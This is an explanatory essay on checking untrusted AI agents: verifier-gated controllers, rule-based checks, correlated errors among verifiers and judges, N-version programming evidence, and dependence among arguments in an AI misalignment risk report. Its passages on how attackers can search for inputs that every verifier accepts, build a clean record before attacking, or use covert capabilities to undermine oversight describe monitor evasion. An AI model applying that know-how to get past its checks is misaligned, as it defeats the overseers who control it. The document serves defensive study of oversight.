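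Language models seldom attach proofs to their plans, but a verifier can often check a plan directly. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*, do this for systems such as a household battery. A conventional solver can calculate a safe and economical action at every step, but it is slow. An untrusted model is faster and proposes several actions in advance. The controller then proceeds in this order:

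1. A verifier simulates the proposed actions and stops at the first one that would break a hard limit, such as the battery's capacity.
2. An estimate of future costs decides how many of the remaining actions are worth taking.
3. The controller carries out those actions. If none is left, it asks the solver for a single action, which the verifier also checks.

For the second step, let *V*(*s*) be the estimated cost from state *s* to the end of the day, *g* the cost of the proposed actions and τ a small tolerance. The controller accepts actions that lead from *s* to *s*′ if

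*g* + *V*(*s*′) ≤ *V*(*s*) + τ|*V*(*s*)|

Suppose the estimated cost is 100 and the tolerance is 2%. The checker would accept actions that cost 40 and leave an estimated remaining cost of 61, because the total of 101 is within the tolerance. It would reject them if they left 65, because the total would be 105.

The estimate *V* may be a neural network. If it is wrong, the household pays too much for electricity, but the battery stays within its limits because the first step does not use the network. Zhou and colleagues show that the two checks have to stay separate. Suppose the battery can hold 10 units and a network predicts its charge with an error of up to 0.5. The network might predict 9.9 for an action that would bring the charge to 10.3, and a check based on that prediction would allow the action.

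The experiments support this division of labour. One language model with 12 billion parameters broke a limit in 98% of trials when its actions went straight to the battery. With the controller in between, neither that model nor any other source of proposals caused a violation. One simulated attacker knew the verifier and the cost estimates and chose its proposals to cause as many violations as possible. It caused none, but the controller had to call the solver at every step, so the time savings disappeared. On a larger problem, deciding which power stations should run, an 8-billion-parameter language model made the system almost three times as fast and raised the cost by 2.1%.

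A trained network could also replace the solver altogether. In the battery tests, doing so cost about 50% more than using the solver at every step, compared with 7% more when a network of the same kind only made proposals.

The guarantee holds only if a safe action always exists and the verifier's simulation is accurate. A battery that can safely sit idle meets the first condition, but an aircraft may not. If the battery has aged and holds 8 units while the simulation still assumes 10, the verifier will approve actions the battery can't carry out. An engineer can discover this by measuring the battery, which is a far easier way to test a verifier than collecting labelled examples of harmful intent.

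### What a rule can decide

Rules of this kind suit requirements that refer to recorded facts. Many requirements have one part that ordinary code can decide and another that it can't:

| Requirement | What ordinary code can check | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Payment limit | This payment plus earlier ones against the limit | Whether the purchase was sensible |
| Permitted files | The file's actual location against a list | Whether the edit improves the file |
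| Deletion of old accounts | Closing date and unpaid invoices for every deleted row | Whether somebody still needs the records, perhaps for a lawsuit |
| Honest report | Figures and quotations against their sources | Whether the report misleads by what it leaves out |
| Good summary | Length, format and required items | Whether it covers what matters to the reader |

Even simple rules need care. A limit of $1,000 per payment doesn't stop an agent from making ten payments of $900, so the checker has to keep a running total. Checking a file's name is not enough either, because a harmless name may point to a protected file. Oversights like these are ordinary programming errors, though, and somebody who finds one can correct it and add a test.

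The last two rows are different because nobody has defined the property in terms that a program can evaluate. Similarly, Kang and Kim argue that no deductive check can settle whether a probability estimated from data is correct, because that depends on the world, whereas a formal system fixes what counts as a proof. Honesty also depends on facts outside the text, such as what the author knew and what the reader will conclude. If the coding agent reports "I deleted 412 accounts and found no problems", a query can confirm the number of deleted accounts. Checking whether the agent noticed something odd and failed to mention it still requires a probe or a judge, and both have weaknesses.

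Turning more of a judgement into rules can also make a check worse. A rule that every summary must mention five items is easy to enforce, but an agent optimised against it may produce summaries that mention all five and explain none. The checker always applies the rule correctly, but the rule measures something other than quality, as a reward model can, and keeping the checker small doesn't prevent this.

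Ordinary code can do most of the checking for the database change. The company can run the change inside a transaction, a group of operations that the database can undo. Before the change becomes permanent, a query lists every row it removed or altered. The release step goes ahead only if all the deleted accounts closed more than seven years ago, none has an unpaid invoice and nothing else is different. The trusted base for this check contains the query, the database software and the invoice records. The agent's wording and the judge's leniency can no longer cause a false acceptance, though a clerk who marks the wrong invoice as paid still can.

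Somebody has to write such a rule for each new type of request. A language model could draft it, but an employee would have to read the draft as carefully as Bloom read the formal conjectures, because an error in the rule would approve the wrong deletions every time. This is worth the effort for a request that comes up every month, but for a one-off request such as "tidy up the duplicate customer records", writing an exact rule may take longer than doing the job by hand. The company will probably leave one-off requests to the judge, and can limit the damage from a wrong verdict with a general rule, such as that no single change may delete more than 50 rows.

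## Combining several verifiers whose errors may coincide

The company's one-off requests still depend on a probe and a judge, and neither is reliable enough to use alone. Adding a second imperfect verifier can make false acceptances much rarer, barely affect them or make them more common. The effect depends on the rule that combines the two verdicts and on how often both are wrong on the same case.

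### Both must accept, or either may

In the database example, a change goes ahead only if the probe and the judge both accept it, so both must fail for a bad change to be accepted. In that sense, the second verifier shrinks the part of the trusted base that has to work every time.

Few companies would deliberately choose the opposite rule, where one judge's approval is enough, but they can easily introduce it by accident. Suppose employees complain about refusals, and the company lets them send a refused change to a second judge who can approve it alone. Either judge can now release a bad change, so adding the second judge enlarges the trusted base.

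The rules have the reverse effect on false alarms. Suppose each verifier misses 5% of bad changes and refuses 4% of sound ones. The table compares independent errors with errors that have a correlation of 0.5:

| Rule | Bad changes released, independent | Bad changes released, correlated | Sound changes refused, independent | Sound changes refused, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier alone | 5% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
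| Both must accept | 0.25% | 2.6% | 7.8% | 5.9% |
| Either may accept | 9.8% | 7.4% | 0.16% | 2.1% |

Out of 10,000 changes, 100 of them bad, one verifier would release five bad changes and refuse 396 sound ones. Requiring a second, independent verifier to accept as well would stop nearly all of those five but refuse about 380 more sound changes, or 80 for each extra bad change stopped. If an employee needs five minutes to review a refusal, stopping one more bad change takes almost seven hours of work, which may be reasonable for deletions that nobody can undo. If the two verifiers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second verifier stops half as many bad changes as an independent one would and adds half as many refusals, so the review time per bad change stopped stays the same.

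The code that combines the verdicts remains a single point of failure, and so does anything that both verifiers depend on. Suppose the company uses two judges, and software cuts off the end of long changes before either judge sees them. If 1% of bad changes have their only fault in the missing lines, at least about 1% of bad changes will get past both judges, however good the judges are.

### How often both miss

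Let *p* be the share of bad changes that each verifier misses and ρ the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that a miss by one tells us nothing about the other, and 1 means that they always miss the same changes. Then

P(both miss) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.05 and ρ = 0.5, the probability that the judge and the probe both miss a change is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475 = 0.026, or 2.6%, about ten times the 0.25% that independence would give. When the judge misses a change, the probe also misses it 52.5% of the time instead of 5%. Even a correlation of 0.05 nearly doubles the joint miss rate, to 0.49%.

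Two verifiers can have correlated errors without sharing any parts, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose 4% of bad changes are subtle, and each verifier misses 80% of these and just under 2% of the rest, or 5% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both miss the same 2.6% of all bad changes, nearly all of them subtle.

The calculation also assumes that both verifiers could in principle detect the fault. If the coding agent deletes the wrong accounts by an honest mistake, there is no harmful intent for a probe to detect. Only the judge can catch such mistakes, so the joint miss rate for them is the judge's own miss rate. The company should therefore measure joint misses separately for each type of failure it cares about.

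A developer can check whether two verifiers' errors coincide by running both on the same labelled bad changes and counting the ones that both accept. If each verifier misses 5% of bad changes, a test with 1,000 of them should produce two or three joint misses if the errors are independent and about 26 if their correlation is 0.5, a difference that is easy to detect. Much lower rates are harder to confirm. If each verifier missed one case in 10,000, independent errors would produce one joint miss in 100 million, and showing that the rate was no higher would take about 300 million bad cases. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, reached the same conclusion about software whose failure could kill people in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that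 subjective arguments for it are too weak to replace the experiments.

### Why more votes stop helping

A company could also ask many judges and count their votes. If every pair of votes has correlation ρ, the average of *n* votes is only as precise as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As *n* grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| Correlation | 2 votes | 10 votes | 100 votes | Ceiling |
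|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the average of a hundred judges is less precise by this measure than the average of two independent ones. The formula covers only the precision of an average, so it can't replace a count of joint misses. If three verifiers each miss 5%, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the share that all three miss could be anywhere from 0.25% to 2.6%. The third verifier could catch anywhere from none to nine-tenths of what the first two jointly miss, and the pairwise correlations don't determine how much.

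Majority votes have a similar problem. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a student's forum post, examines this problem in a proposed form of AI debate, where a system breaks its claim into smaller ones and supports each with several pieces of evidence. One of the method's guarantees relies on a majority vote over that evidence and requires the pieces to have independent errors. If they do, the chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially as evidence is added. If all the pieces share a blind spot, they fail together, and the majority is wrong as often as a single piece. Checking the pieces one at a time would not reveal the shared errors, because each piece has the expected error rate.

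The post uses a standard inequality from probability theory to find the worst case for a given correlation. For a very large number of votes, it limits the chance of a wrong majority to

ρ*p*(1 − *p*) / (ρ*p*(1 − *p*) + (½ − *p*)²)

If each verifier errs with probability *p* = 0.05 and the correlation between any two verifiers' errors is ρ = 0.1, no number of votes can guarantee that the chance of a wrong majority is below 2.3%. If the errors were independent, adding votes would bring that chance as close to zero as anyone wanted.

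### When an attacker looks for shared failures

All these rates are averages over a collection of bad changes, and an attacker doesn't pick changes at random from that collection. Suppose the two verifiers' errors are independent and they jointly miss 0.25% of bad changes. An attacker who can submit 1,000 varied bad changes has a 92% chance of getting at least one through. If the same trick keeps working, the attacker can then succeed every time, just as a car can misread the same altered stop sign every time.

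Average correlation is therefore the wrong measure of security. If each verifier has a miss rate of 5% and their correlation is −0.03, both would still miss the same input about 0.1% of the time, and an attacker needs only one such input. The company needs to know whether there are inputs that both verifiers wrongly accept, and how hard it is to find one. An attacker who has copies of both can search without submitting anything, so limiting attempts would not help. If the attacker can only submit changes, the company can limit attempts, report only the combined verdict and keep at least one verifier private.

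The student's post suggests estimating the correlation between the verifiers' errors from past cases, and not relying on a vote when the worst-case error is too high. This helps against ordinary errors. But as the post acknowledges, a patient adversary could build up a clean record before attacking, and the adversary chooses which errors to correlate.

### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

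Long before language models, engineers had to consider whether redundant components would fail independently. Duplicate hardware works well against wear because two pumps seldom wear out at the same time, but a design fault is present in every copy. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that all software faults are design faults, so the success of redundant hardware doesn't automatically carry over to software.

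N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, tries to solve this by having separate teams write several programs from one specification. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. Some systems instead act only when two programs agree. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by enough, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. Swedish railways set signals to red if two programs disagreed. For a database, an equally simple safe response is to leave the data unchanged.

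*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

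The researchers then ran a million further random tests, compared each program's 241 results per test with those of a carefully checked reference program, and counted any discrepancy as a failure. Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

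A second version can add little even when the correlation between its failures and the first version's looks moderate. Program 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on every one of those tests, although their correlation was about 0.59. If their failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be about 0.3.

In this experiment, two programs could fail on the same input but each get a different one of the 241 results wrong, so comparing their outputs might still reveal a problem. When the only verdicts are "accept" and "refuse", two verifiers that miss the same bad change always agree, so comparing their verdicts doesn't reveal the error.

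The shared faults were mostly subtle. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle is 180 degrees at the middle point or zero at an end point, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can fail in borderline cases when the computer rounds. Neither error came from an unclear specification. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the same mistakes as others.

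About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that compilers and tests may remove individual slips but leave shared misunderstandings. If the second explanation is right, testing verifiers individually can make them more accurate while making their remaining errors more alike.

The experiment covered one application and small programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, written mostly by people with little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and the researchers replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had described the work inaccurately. The original paper concluded only that multiple versions may be less reliable than predicted by a calculation that assumes independent failures, not that they are useless.

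Cost used to be another objection to N-version programming, because *N* versions cost about *N* times as much as one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people have begun experimenting with many versions again. If one model writes every version, they could all contain the same misunderstanding.

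### Errors that language models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines how similar models' mistakes are. For multiple-choice questions, it mainly measures how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. Counting only questions that both models get wrong prevents two good models from looking correlated just because both are usually right. On a question with four options, two models that each picked a wrong answer at random would agree a third of the time.

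The study found that language models' errors were correlated, substantially more so for models that shared a developer or base architecture and for models that were individually accurate. Two other measures, one of which also counted agreement on correct answers, gave similar results. The study acknowledges that some wrong answers are nearly right, so better models tend to choose them, and that some questions are harder than others. Both would make errors coincide even if the models had been developed separately.

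The study identifies which pairs of judges deserve the most suspicion, including the pair a buyer would naturally choose, the two most accurate models available. But it doesn't give the company a value of ρ for its formula. The study's main measure considers only questions that both models get wrong, and the company needs to know how often that happens. For a verdict with only two options, the measure would always be 100%.

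A less accurate second judge can be the better choice if its errors are different. For miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the formula becomes

P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose the first judge misses 5% of bad changes. If a second judge also misses 5%, and its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first judge's, 2.6% of bad changes get past both. If the second judge instead misses 10%, but the correlation is only 0.1, 1.2% get past both. Using the weaker judge therefore more than halves the number of bad changes that get through, even though it misses twice as many on its own. It may also reject more sound changes, so the company should measure that too.

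### What makes errors less likely to coincide

Choosing models from different developers, with different architectures, is a sensible start, but the study's finding about accurate models suggests this won't remove the correlation. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the programmers worked at two universities with different compilers and computers, but the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities.

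Training verifiers on different data should help most with errors that come from gaps in the data. A judge trained on many deletions with unpaid invoices may catch one that another judge would miss. Data from different sources can still share labelling errors if one language model labelled both sets. Different data also can't help when the input lacks the evidence, as with the specification networks' low-resolution signs.

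Using a different kind of check is more promising because its errors can have different causes. A persuasive explanation from the agent may sway a judge but won't affect a database query for unpaid invoices. Both checks can still fail together if they rely on the same faulty invoice records. A second implementation helps only partly, even with conventional checkers. An independent Lean kernel would have rejected most, but not all, of the false proofs that exploited faults in the main kernel in summer 2026.

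Disagreement can reveal some differences between verifiers, but as with reward models, it can't reveal an error they share. Finding a shared error requires a source of answers outside the group, such as people who investigate released changes or the reference program in the 1986 experiment. Knight and Leveson also point out that hardware designers create diversity deliberately, by working out what could make several components fail together and changing the design to prevent it. The company could do the same by listing everything each verifier depends on, as in the table of dependencies for its first database change, and looking for repeated entries.

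### Which support a risk assessment relied on

The same problem arises when people combine arguments instead of verdicts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. It uses eight main claims to support its conclusion that the risk was low for the company's models as of 15 July. These include claims that severe misalignment is unlikely, that safeguards would probably stop the harm, and that the list of ways a catastrophe could happen is sufficient.

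The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic estimates the harm from each type of misalignment as a product of three terms, so the estimate is small if any one term is small enough. This resembles a rule that both verifiers must accept, since a catastrophe requires several protections to fail. Other parts of Anthropic's argument need every step to hold. For example, one part assumes that a misaligned model would make repeated attempts, then concludes that many of them would happen where Anthropic monitors, that Anthropic would detect at least one, and that it would then stop the harm. If each of these four steps had a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold would be only about 66%.

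The first claim, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (abilities to undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and control them), affects many of the others. The absence of observed severe misalignment is good evidence that there is little of it if models lack these capabilities, but much weaker evidence if they have them. Monitoring is also less likely to stop harm if they have them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two supports each have a 10% chance of failing. If they are independent, both fail 1% of the time. If both fail whenever a shared premise is false, and there is an 8% chance that it is, both fail at least 8% of the time, so treating the supports as independent would greatly overstate the strength of the case.

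METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, provided an outside check. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version suggested to them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

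METR's agreement therefore supports the safeguards less than the shared conclusion might suggest. METR expected low risk mainly because it believed the models' capabilities were limited, and that reason would remain even if the alignment training had failed. It would disappear if the models proved much more capable than METR believed, and METR did not consider the remaining reasons strong enough to replace it. The absence of a catastrophe also provides little evidence that monitoring works if the models could not have caused one.

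METR's review was not fully independent of Anthropic's assessment either. The reviewers describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so an error in the underlying evidence could have misled both organisations. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, although the reviewers state that it made no redactions and that they did not change their conclusions. They still disagreed with Anthropic about which arguments were strong, despite relying on the same evidence. The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, whose errors are more likely to coincide with those of the models under assessment.

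Limited capabilities are a legitimate reason to expect low risk, but this reason weakens as models improve. METR had already relied partly on it in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), when it agreed that the risk from the much less capable Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. METR had access to extensive non-public data for its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined a separate risk, from models that automate AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.
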